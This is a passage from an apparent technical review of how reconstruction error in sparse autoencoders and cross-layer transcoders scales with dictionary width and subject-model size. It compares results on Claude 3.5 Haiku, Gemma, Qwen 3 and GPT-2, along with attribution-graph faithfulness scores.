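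How much tiling matters depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about six times as many features. With $\alpha=0.07$ and the same $\beta$, it finds almost ten times as many, so tiling would hardly matter. The model also assumes that each dictionary entry represents only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real language model.

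### Whether real dictionaries do this

Michaud and colleagues left this question open, partly because $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. On artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries. They think the best argument against harmful tiling is that the loss plateaus early when features also vary in strength. They weren't sure what would happen on a manifold that ripples through many extra dimensions, as the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does to some extent.

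The value of $\alpha$ is also unclear. The team inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope features fire. But in their model, the measured exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 would equal $1+\alpha$ rather than $\alpha$, making $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. A second, "highly speculative" estimate uses the scaling laws of language models themselves and gives 0.07 or 0.34. Both values are above 0.05, so some tiling would occur if real manifolds behaved like the hollow spheres.

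The team also looked for tiling directly, in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Features packed closely along a manifold should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but the team found few features that did. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 features were almost parallel to another feature. In the one SAE they examined further, that other feature was dead in every case.

Later work weakens this test. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied manifolds for concepts such as colours, dates and temperatures at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that features belonging to the same manifold often didn't point in similar directions. Firing together was a better sign that features shared a manifold, although this comparison used only three features for each of three manifolds.

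Bhalla and colleagues also found tiling. In all five types of SAE they trained, reconstructing a manifold took more features than its dimensions required, and many of these features covered only part of it. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some features for the last digit and others for the decade. An attribution graph built from such features would spread one quantity over several nodes, even if the error nodes were small.

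The width law depends mainly on whether the number of features per manifold keeps growing as the dictionary widens. Bhalla and colleagues compared only two widths, one double the other, and didn't measure this. Gurnee and colleagues provide weak evidence that the number may not grow much, since they found the counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in dictionaries of different sizes, with only some splitting.

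The measured exponents also suggest that slow tiling doesn't account for all of the error. If manifolds with a $\beta$ of 0.05 dominated the error, total error should fall with an exponent near 0.05, but even the plain exponents at the three Gemma 2 2B layers were 0.12 or more. Such manifolds could still account for part of the error. A 64-fold widening removes only 19% of their loss, so slow tiling could also produce an apparent floor.

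### What this implies for larger subject models

On the geometric account, a larger model should be harder to reconstruct if its activations have a higher intrinsic dimension or more curvature. The evidence on dimension is mixed. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measured six models from three families and found a peak intrinsic dimension between 19 and 22 in all of them. The larger model in each family had 6 to 12 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its peak dimension was at most 1.4 higher.

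Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, covered a wider range of model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters in the Pythia family. On ordinary text, intrinsic dimension rose by 0.0017 for each dimension added to the residual stream. They describe this as stable, but the largest model's residual stream has about 5,000 more dimensions than the smallest's, which adds up to an increase of about 9 in intrinsic dimension. Under the rough $4/d$ rule, an increase from 10 to 19 would nearly halve the width exponent. On their artificial sentences, the increase was smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

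The number of directions the activations occupy grew much faster. On ordinary text, Lee and colleagues found that capturing 99% of the variance took 0.81 more directions for each dimension added to the residual stream. If intrinsic dimension stays about the same while the activations spread into more directions, the manifold must bend more or consist of more separate parts. Either would make a larger model's activations harder to reconstruct with a fixed number of active features. This might help explain OpenAI's finding that larger models have worse exponents at $k=32$, but it is an inference because Lee and colleagues didn't measure curvature. Mabrok measured curvature and found very little at any layer, but used a different measure from the Gemma study and reported no trend with model size.

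Another explanation is possible under Michaud and colleagues' model. A larger model probably represents more rare features, which would lengthen the tail of the feature distribution and lower $\alpha$. Error would then fall more slowly with width, as OpenAI observed, but tiling would become less likely because $\alpha$ would be more likely to fall below $\beta$. If tiling already dominated, a longer tail wouldn't change the exponent, since $\beta$ depends only on the manifolds' shapes.

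A long tail of rare features is a reason to build wider dictionaries, while curvature is more a reason to let more features fire or to use dictionary components that can curve. We can't tell from existing measurements which matters more in a frontier model. The Gemma study is the only one of these that compares geometry with dictionary error in models of different sizes, and it covers only two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It also covers only the residual stream, so it doesn't measure the curvature of what MLP layers compute, which is what a transcoder has to reproduce.

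## Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders on a small model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders of several widths on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured how well the transcoders reproduced what the MLP layers compute, which studies of the residual stream can't show. Their work is the most direct published comparison of one tracing method on two model sizes. Haiku's largest transcoder had nearly twice the error of the small model's largest, even though it had three times as many features and more of them were active on each token.

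### The two largest runs

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, total over all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active features per token (L0), all layers | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error, averaged over layers | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training data | pretraining text | pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Sparsity penalty | same at every width | raised with width |

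These errors are squared, so their square roots give the length of the error vector relative to the typical variation in the MLP output. That is about 34% for the small model and about 47% for Haiku. Other things being equal, edges from error nodes would be about 1.4 times as strong in Haiku's graphs.

The L0 values count active features across the whole model, so they aren't comparable with the 32 active features that OpenAI allowed at a single layer. In the small model, 88 active features over 17 layers average about five per layer. But a CLT feature also writes to later layers, so if the active features are spread evenly, an average of about 47 contribute to each MLP output.

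### What could explain the gap

Haiku's transcoder probably wasn't narrower than the small model's, in either total or active features per layer. Anthropic hasn't published how many layers Haiku has, but Haiku would need more than 51 for its transcoder to have fewer total features per layer, and more than 45 for it to have fewer active ones.

Haiku's transcoder also got more training for its width, with about 530 tokens per feature compared with 300 for the small model. Its L0 was higher too, so its average feature fired nearly five times as often during training. That might still be too little training if Haiku has a longer tail of rare features.

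The difference in data is a more serious confound. The small model has had only pretraining, so the team used only pretraining text for its transcoders. For Haiku's transcoders, the team also used fine-tuning data. This could have raised Haiku's error even if the two models had been the same size, and the paper has no run that separates the effect of the data from the effect of model size.

The sparsity penalty makes it hard to compare how much width reduced error on each model. On the small model, L0 stayed roughly constant as the transcoders got wider, so the fall in error is mostly due to width and the longer training that came with it. On Haiku, the team raised the penalty with width, and L0 fell along with the error. Error would therefore have fallen more if the team had widened the transcoders at a fixed L0.

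Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's number of layers or the width of its residual stream, so nobody outside the company can tell how much larger its reconstruction task was than the small model's. Even with those figures, two models would be too few to fit a law for how error grows with model size.

Haiku's error was much higher than the small model's, even though its transcoder had more features and a higher L0, both of which should have lowered the error. Unless the data mix accounts for most of the gap, matching the small model's error at Haiku's L0 would take well over three times as many features as the small model's transcoder had, if extra width can do it at all. In a more controlled experiment, OpenAI found that larger models needed wider autoencoders to reach the same error.

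### Graph scores on the small model

The team also built attribution graphs for the small model on 260 prompts, all short passages from the non-book portion of the Pile, a public text collection. They compared CLTs and PLTs of several widths, along with the model's own neurons after setting weak activations to zero.

Completeness and replacement scores both rose with width. Ameisen and colleagues describe the gains as large but diminishing. Switching from PLTs to CLTs gave the biggest improvement.

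The averages over the 260 prompts appear only in charts. The scores that the paper gives as numbers come from single example graphs:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT, 10 million features | PLTs, 10 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | an analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |

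The first prompt comes from a hand-picked set the team used while developing the method, and the second probably does too. The linked graphs are pruned, and it is unclear whether the scores were calculated before or after pruning. The error-node shares of 39% for the CLT and 63% for the PLTs are therefore only examples, and the averages could differ noticeably.

The two completeness scores are almost the same, while the replacement scores are far apart. In a simple chain, the replacement score is completeness raised to the power of the number of steps. Applying that rule to the published figures gives

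$$0.80^{2.3}\approx 0.60,\qquad 0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$$

The actual replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt, but there is a reason to expect a rough match. Suppose every node gets a share $c$ of its input from non-error nodes, and without errors a share $q_\ell$ of the influence on the output would arrive in $\ell$ steps. The replacement score is then

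$$R=\sum_\ell q_\ell\,c^\ell\;\le\;c^{\,m}$$

where $m$ is the average length of the paths, weighted by the influence that survives. This is how the team computed path length. The two sides are equal if all paths have the same length. Otherwise the rule gives a score that is somewhat too high.

The same rule suggests that the CLT's lead on this prompt comes mostly from shorter paths. If the PLTs had paths of 2.3 steps and kept their completeness of 0.78, their replacement score would be about 0.56. If they kept their longer paths but matched the CLT's completeness, their score would be only 0.44.

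### What this means for deeper models

If paths become longer in deeper models, the error at each step has to fall to keep the replacement score constant. With paths twice as long, at 4.6 steps, a completeness of 0.80 would give a replacement score of 0.36. Raising the score back to 0.61 would require a completeness of 0.90. The share of input that comes from error nodes would have to halve, which means reducing the squared error to roughly a quarter of its current value.

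It isn't clear how much longer the paths would get. A CLT feature can write to every later layer, so an extra layer in the subject model doesn't have to add a step to the graph. But a more capable model may carry out computations with more steps, which the graph should show.

Ameisen and colleagues reported average graph scores only for the small model, so any figure for Haiku is a guess. If the input from error nodes were 1.4 times as large relative to all other input, consistent with Haiku's longer error vectors, completeness on the example prompt would drop from 0.80 to about 0.74. The replacement score would be about 0.51 if path length stayed the same and 0.26 if paths were twice as long.

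### How much better CLTs are at equal cost

In the small model, a CLT has about five times as many parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features. Each PLT feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, while each CLT feature has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues report that when both were given the same training compute, CLTs still did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

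A later comparison found a smaller advantage for CLTs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, trained both types on GPT-2 small for their report *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). They gave the PLTs four times as many features so that the parameter counts were roughly equal. The CLTs generally had better replacement scores, but the authors say the PLTs were not dramatically worse.

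*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) found that CLTs and PLTs also performed very similarly in image models. It compared their classification accuracy with the MLPs replaced, which wouldn't reflect the benefit of shorter paths in a graph.

The GPT-2 experiments also tested whether lower reconstruction error leads to better graphs. Among transcoders of the same type, error and replacement score were highly correlated. Both Anthropic runs used the same type of transcoder, so Haiku's higher error probably means worse graphs. However, the correlation comes from transcoders trained on a single model.

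Across transcoder types, lower reconstruction error did not always come with a better replacement score. When Lindsey and colleagues added a direct linear connection from a per-layer transcoder's input to its output, the error fell but the replacement score did not improve. The linear connection passes along whatever is in the residual stream, including errors from earlier layers. All of this helps lower the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features helps the replacement score.

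Ameisen and colleagues suggested that training the replacement model to preserve the subject model's outputs might reduce the weight of error nodes at the same reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, using PLTs with the linear connection. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and reconstruction error barely changed, at about 0.23. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Lindsey and colleagues think a different balance between the two training objectives might have worked better.

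### Running the small model without error nodes

With the error nodes removed and attention running normally, the small model using the 10-million-feature CLT had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The match rate rose with dictionary width and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still gives a match rate of about 50% for this method.

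The team measured the 50% match rate only on prompts where the small model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding high-confidence tokens probably lowers the rate, because it removes easy cases such as the second half of a common word. Excluding tokens that the model got wrong probably raises it, because in many of those cases several tokens are almost equally likely and a small error can change the top one. The rate on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

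This filter makes Anthropic's result hard to compare with others. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 590,000 total features and an L0 of 79 on GPT-2 small. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% and calls this consistent with Anthropic's result. But it doesn't describe a similar filter, so the higher figure may not mean that Goodfire's CLT is better.

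### When error nodes hide the answer

Average scores also hide how badly the method can do on an individual prompt. The clearest example is the scrambled malware request, which began "Write an office macro TAhT SEaRChEs fOS". The graph contains refusal-related features on the first tokens of the model's reply, but error nodes hide what activated them. The model may have recognised the word for passwords despite the spelling, or reacted to the attempt at disguise.

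Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is very unlike the transcoder's training text. Widening the dictionary wouldn't necessarily help with such a prompt, since the transcoder would learn the extra features from the same kind of text. They suggest training the transcoder further on the kind of data that researchers want to study. That is difficult with jailbreaks, because people keep inventing new ones.

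The problem extends beyond strange prompts. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for several small open models and say that in many cases error nodes were too prevalent for them to trace the important circuits.

### Wider dictionaries have narrower features

Widening a dictionary can also make graphs harder to read in ways that the error doesn't measure. But the features themselves scored as more interpretable with width on two tests that Ameisen and colleagues ran using Claude. In one test, Claude saw examples of text that activated each of two features and had to guess which feature a new example belonged to. In the other, it had to guess which of two similar prompts had activated a feature.

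But the features also became more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature at any width that fired on all of them. One feature in the 300,000-feature CLT fired on six. In the 30-million-feature CLT, almost half of the "during" features fired on only one prompt.

A narrow feature can be easy to identify and still be a poor unit of explanation. If twelve different features produce the same word across twelve prompts, a reader has to notice that they do the same job and group them by hand. The team grouped features this way throughout the paper, and says it takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

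### Wider dictionaries may respond less faithfully

The team also tested whether the local replacement model responds to changes in its activations the same way the subject model does. They made the same change in both models, with attention patterns frozen, and compared the effects on later layers. The effects should match if the graph describes the real mechanism.

One layer after the change, the two effects matched fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over the following layers. The effects still pointed in broadly similar directions, but their sizes could be very different. The team suspects this is partly because the normalisation denominators in the local replacement model are frozen.

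Wider CLTs did slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. The difference in direction is small, and the paper shows it in a chart without a statistical test, so it may not hold in general. Still, the wider dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, and they should have done better if lower error reliably meant a closer match to the model's mechanisms. The PLTs predicted directions about as well as the CLTs. After several layers, the mismatch in size grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

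A separate test gave a more favourable result. On 20 prompts, the team removed features one at a time and measured how other features changed. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. But when attention is frozen, a direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph, because the connection is linear and the graph already contains its strength. Knock-on effects are a better test of the graph, but a single correlation over all pairs doesn't separate them from direct effects.

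### Why a CLT may skip steps

CLT features can write to many layers at once, which shortens paths but may also lead a CLT to leave out steps that the subject model takes. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the PLT graph, features for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's simpler graph doesn't show this exchange, which is an error if the exchange happens in the subject model.

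*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that training rewards this kind of shortcut. Its main evidence is a tiny model with a known mechanism, which computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\text{ AND }(c\text{ XOR }d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model's first layer computes the parts needed for the two XORs, and its second layer combines them into the answer. A CLT trained on this model reproduced both layers perfectly without any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the answer, so a graph built from this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, with zero error. PLTs trained on the same model did capture the second step.

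The sparsity penalty explains why training a CLT might favor the lookup table. In Anthropic's version, the penalty on a feature depends on its activation and on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes equally strongly to 16 layers, this length is only $\sqrt{16}=4$ times the length for one layer. Using a separate feature at each layer would incur 16 times the penalty of a single one. For a strongly active feature, the penalty's tanh has levelled off, so writing to more layers adds almost nothing to the penalty.

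The researchers also looked for signs of this in real language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, almost all of the contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, while in PLT graphs the contribution built up steadily through the model.

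The two methods can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. When Gemma 2 2B continues the text of the MIT software licence with the word "sell", the CLT graph suggests that the model has simply memorised the passage, while the PLT graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The features therefore seem to do more than help the model recall memorised text, and the researchers could not find a counterpart to them in the CLT.

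### How strong the criticism is

The toy model proves that a CLT can have zero error and the wrong mechanism. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in practice, because it has only 16 possible inputs and a lookup table for them needs very few features. A language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete table, which may force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps.

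Some readers of an early write-up objected that getting the mechanism wrong matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test of this. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that the test would be interesting but thought it wouldn't settle the question, because two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. An explanation that confused the two methods would still be wrong.

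Another reader suggested that the licence example might be one feature that this particular CLT missed. Lange replied that the way CLTs are trained makes them miss features in the middle layers, and that the team was working on more examples. Gemma's actual mechanism isn't known, so the CLT may also be right about the licence, with the PLTs adding steps that the model doesn't take.

The evidence on early layers is also mixed. In its contribution to the report by Lindsey and colleagues, Google DeepMind describes the opposite pattern, in which the number of active features generally rises through the model and then drops sharply in the last few layers. DeepMind's transcoders kept a fixed number of the strongest features and had no penalty on decoder length, so they could write to extra layers without penalty. If a low penalty on writing to extra layers were enough to push features into the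 early layers, DeepMind should have seen this too.

The researchers' preferred fix is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to 16 layers incurs 16 times the penalty of writing to one. Someone who tried a version of this on CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models, saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be the reason, since it still caps the penalty on a strongly active feature.

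### Other ways to get the mechanism wrong

PLTs can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Normally the transcoder learned the right features, two for each input. But when 5% of the training examples were copies of a single data point, it also learned a feature, absent from the layer itself, that recognised that point and produced the matching output. This made the activations sparser, because one memorising feature could replace three general ones.

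Olah found that training the transcoder to match the layer's *Jacobian* as well as its output may remedy memorisation. The Jacobian describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. A memorising feature responds to the wrong inputs, so it increases the mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. In the toy model, training on the Jacobian removed the feature almost completely. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a transcoder should ignore.

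Wider dictionaries have more room for such features, and ordinary training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. This might partly explain why Anthropic's wider CLTs responded slightly less faithfully to changes, but that is a guess.

Goodfire compared a CLT with a mechanism that researchers had already studied in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it, for a wide range of starting years. Goodfire found CLT features that were clearly relevant to the task but worked differently. One contributed only when the starting year was between 06 and 14. Others promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Part of the difference may arise because Goodfire chose features from the graph for this one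 prompt, which favours features specific to a starting year near 11, while the earlier work had pooled many prompts.

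## Open transcoders for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters

Using one training recipe on several models from the same family would test the effect of model size more cleanly than Anthropic's two runs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released transcoders that would allow this test. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but doesn't report how the transcoders' error changes with model size.

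### One recipe for five models

Each layer of each model has per-layer transcoders with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, at L0 targets of 10 and 100. Four layers per model also have transcoders with about 65,000 features, at L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. The team used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, and trained on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data. For the chat versions of the models, they trained the same transcoders further on the models' replies to user prompts.

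The paper defines two measures of quality, FVU and the loss added by splicing in the reconstruction, but its chart of these against L0 covers only residual-stream SAEs on the 1B model. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B chat model gives widths and ranges of L0 but no errors, so I can't tabulate error or added loss by model size. The table instead compares the two widths with the number of neurons in one MLP layer, using Gemma 3's published dimensions.

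| Subject model | Layers | Residual stream | Neurons per layer | 16k dictionary, features per neuron | 262k dictionary, features per neuron | CLTs released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 128 | yes |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 6,912 | 2.4 | 38 | yes |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 1.6 | 26 | no |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 15,360 | 1.1 | 17 | no |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 21,504 | 0.8 | 12 | no |

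A fixed width is therefore much smaller relative to a larger model. On the 27B model, the narrower transcoder has fewer features than the MLP has neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below 4. They seem to mean relative to the number of neurons, since they say the rule practically excludes mixture-of-experts models, which have very many. On that reading, the 16k transcoders are too narrow for every model except the smallest, while the 262k ones are wide enough for all of them.

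The transcoders come with and without a *skip connection*, a linear map that runs straight from the MLP's input to its output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The skip connection reproduces the roughly linear part of the MLP without using any features, and McDougall and colleagues found that it lowered FVU at a given L0. It also makes it harder to compare models of different sizes, because L0 doesn't count the skip connection, which is larger relative to the rest of the transcoder in larger models. The skip connection has $d^2$ parameters and the rest of the transcoder has about $2nd$, so with 16,384 features it adds 2% to the parameters on the 270M model and 16% on the 27B model.

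Lower error from a skip connection may not improve the graph. It didn't on GPT-2 small, but on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip transcoders had better replacement scores at a given L0, though still worse than those of CLTs. The Gemma team compared graphs on only one prompt, using the 1B chat model. On that prompt, skip connections let a given number of nodes account for more of the influence on the output, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders.

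### Why the larger models have no CLTs

DeepMind trained CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models, with 256,000 or 512,000 features, apparently counted across all layers. The paper gives no explicit reason for leaving out the larger models, but it describes the main difficulty, which is that the number of decoder vectors in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers if the number of features per layer is fixed. With 16,384 features per layer, a CLT would have about 7 billion parameters for the 1B model and 180 billion for the 27B model.

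The team processed only the active features, which kept computation roughly proportional to the number of layers. This doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so they split the decoder across many devices. They also started each multi-layer dictionary from features that single-layer dictionaries had learned, leaving out near-duplicates from later layers.

### Larger models fill the dictionary with neurons

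Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted *neuron features* in the Gemma 3 transcoders. These features read from and write to almost the same directions as a single neuron in the original MLP. Their share of the dictionary rose with model size, from 3.6% for the 1B model to 7.2% for the 4B, 10.7% for the 12B and 17.7% for the 27B. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise to larger models having more neurons while the dictionary width stays constant.

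The numbers fit that explanation fairly well. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate units. If the four dictionaries each have 262,144 features, giving every unit one feature would use 5%, 8%, 12% and 16% of the features, respectively.

Layers vary widely around this average. In the late layers of the 27B model, neuron features make up 37% of the dictionary, over twice as many as there would be with one per neuron. Some neurons must therefore have several features, which may be copies or may split the neuron's activity into narrower cases. Either way, if the dictionary size is fixed, a larger model leaves fewer features to represent anything other than individual neurons.

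This doesn't establish the reconstruction error. Neuron features fire much more often than other features, and in late layers their share of all activations rose from 58% on the 1B model to 83% on the 27B model, so they could be a good use of the available width. But the larger model probably also has more features that don't match any neuron, and if so, the transcoder has less room for them.

### The Qwen 3 transcoders

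Hanna and colleagues' transcoders for Qwen 3 also have a fixed width of 163,840 features per layer, for models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. This is 160 times the dimension of the residual stream in the smallest model and 32 times that in the largest. The transcoders use plain ReLU, which doesn't fix the number of active features, so L0 may vary with model size.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used these transcoders to test whether models choose a word before they reach it. In one task, a model must anticipate "accountant" to correctly continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Only the 14B model did this reliably, and its graphs contained features for the upcoming noun. Turning these features off made the model less likely to choose "an". Multiplying their activations by five on prompts where models had failed made "an" more likely, including in the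 4B and 8B models.

A fixed dictionary width of 163,840 was enough to find features with real effects at every size from 4B to 14B, at least for short, simple tasks. Planning features were seldom active in the 0.6B and 1.7B models. Insufficient width probably doesn't explain this, because these models have the widest dictionaries relative to their size.

The paper's description of the transcoders gives no reconstruction errors, and its main results don't include error-node shares by model size. In passing, Shabalin and Piotrowski call the Qwen 3 4B transcoders weak. The paper does report the share of influence on the output that passes through planning features. This share is small in every model and larger when the model correctly chooses "an".

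The cap on feature nodes in these graphs would also complicate any comparison of error-node shares. Each graph has at most 7,500 feature nodes, whatever the model's size. On a 25-token prompt, this allows about 11 features per token per layer in the 28-layer 0.6B model and 7.5 in the 40-layer 14B model. If the omitted features counted as error, as they do in Anthropic's pruned graphs, the larger model could have a higher error-node share even if its transcoders were equally accurate.

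### Graph scores from two smaller projects

Other groups have published graph scores for CLTs on open models, though each used its own recipe. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a software library for training CLTs and building graphs from them. They report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95.

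These figures cover both models together, so they don't show whether the larger one did worse. The Llama CLT has 65,536 features for each of 16 layers. The team trained it on 300 million tokens, or about 290 tokens per feature, which is close to the 300 per feature for Anthropic's small model. The team also tried training directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

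*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which CLT features fire in a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. In the simplest version, *Per-Layer TopK*, the 10 strongest features fire at each of the model's 36 layers, making 360 per token. Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others, and with this method FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last.

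*Cross-Layer TopK* pools the features from all layers and keeps the 360 strongest. Most layers from 10 to 22 then have 12 to 14 active features, while the last layer averages 0.9. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and worsened in the last nine.

| CLT | Subject model | Features, all layers | L0, all layers | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one example graph | 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
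| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 million (Llama) | unclear | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, JumpReLU | Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Per-Layer TopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cross-Layer TopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

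At the same L0, pooling raised the replacement score by 0.04, which lowered the share of input coming from error nodes from 42% to 38%. Zhuo and colleagues credit better reconstruction, but the improvement in FVU seems too small to explain this relative drop of over 7%, because it shortens the average error vector by only about 1%. The larger gains in the hardest layers may account for some of the difference.

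Another possible reason is that pooling favours features in early layers. The method ranks a feature by its activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors, so a feature that writes to many layers has an advantage. Layer 3 gets 13.8 active features even though it is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues link this to the small penalty for writing to later layers. Some of the higher replacement score could therefore come from shortcuts like the lookup table in the toy XOR model.

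The study also measured how width affects a CLT's error with L0 held fixed, which was not possible with Anthropic's runs on Haiku. Between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, error fell as $n^{-0.16}$, so halving it would take about 76 times as many features. The exponent comes from a fourfold range of widths and a fit without an error floor, so it is weak evidence of how error would behave with much wider dictionaries.

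### Why these scores can't be compared with Anthropic's

In the table, Draye and colleagues' CLTs have about twice the reconstruction error of Anthropic's small-model CLT but a much better replacement score. The scores depend heavily on L0, the choice of prompts and how much of the graph remains after pruning, so the better score does not show that Draye and colleagues' CLTs explain more of their subject models.

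L0 affects the scores because they sum absolute values. Suppose a later feature takes input from $n$ active features whose contributions are similar in size and random in sign. If the length of the full reconstruction stays fixed, each contribution shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and their absolute values sum to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Doubling $n$ then gives the features 41% more weight, while the error node's weight stays the same. Completeness would rise from 0.80 to 0.85 with no improvement in reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues allow about twice as many active features per layer as Anthropic's small-model CLT uses.

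Zhuo and colleagues found something similar in practice with their JumpReLU CLT. It has the highest error of the methods they compared, but a higher replacement score than Per-Layer TopK. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error nodes.

Scores also depend on the prompts, since some give a much shorter route to the answer than others. Zhuo and colleagues used 100 prompts on which the model correctly predicts a fairly rare next token that hasn't already appeared in the text, and excluded prompts where the model gave that token a probability above about 0.82. The table's scores for Anthropic's CLT come from a single hand-picked prompt. Draye and colleagues don't describe their prompts alongside their scores, but one example graph, for 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77.

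Another difference is that Zhuo and colleagues trace influence only to the most likely next token, whereas Anthropic averages over several candidate tokens.

Pruning can also change L0 after training. Lindsey and colleagues found that the best way to get a sparse graph is to train a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the rest. Two graphs with the same number of nodes can therefore come from transcoders with very different L0.

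The scores within Zhuo and colleagues' experiment are comparable, and they suggest that larger models may have longer paths. If the same share of input comes from error at each step, a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 imply paths of at most about 4.7 steps. That is roughly double the 2.3 steps in Anthropic's small-model example, and it matches the earlier estimate of the completeness needed for paths twice as long. But the 8B model's higher completeness may come partly from its higher L0, so it isn't evidence that the model's transcoder is more accurate.

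### Transcoders and SAEs up to 1.4 billion parameters

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and Chlenski, 2024) did train the same kind of dictionary on several model sizes and publish the results. It compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, using one layer each from GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At the time, it wasn't clear that a transcoder could match an SAE.

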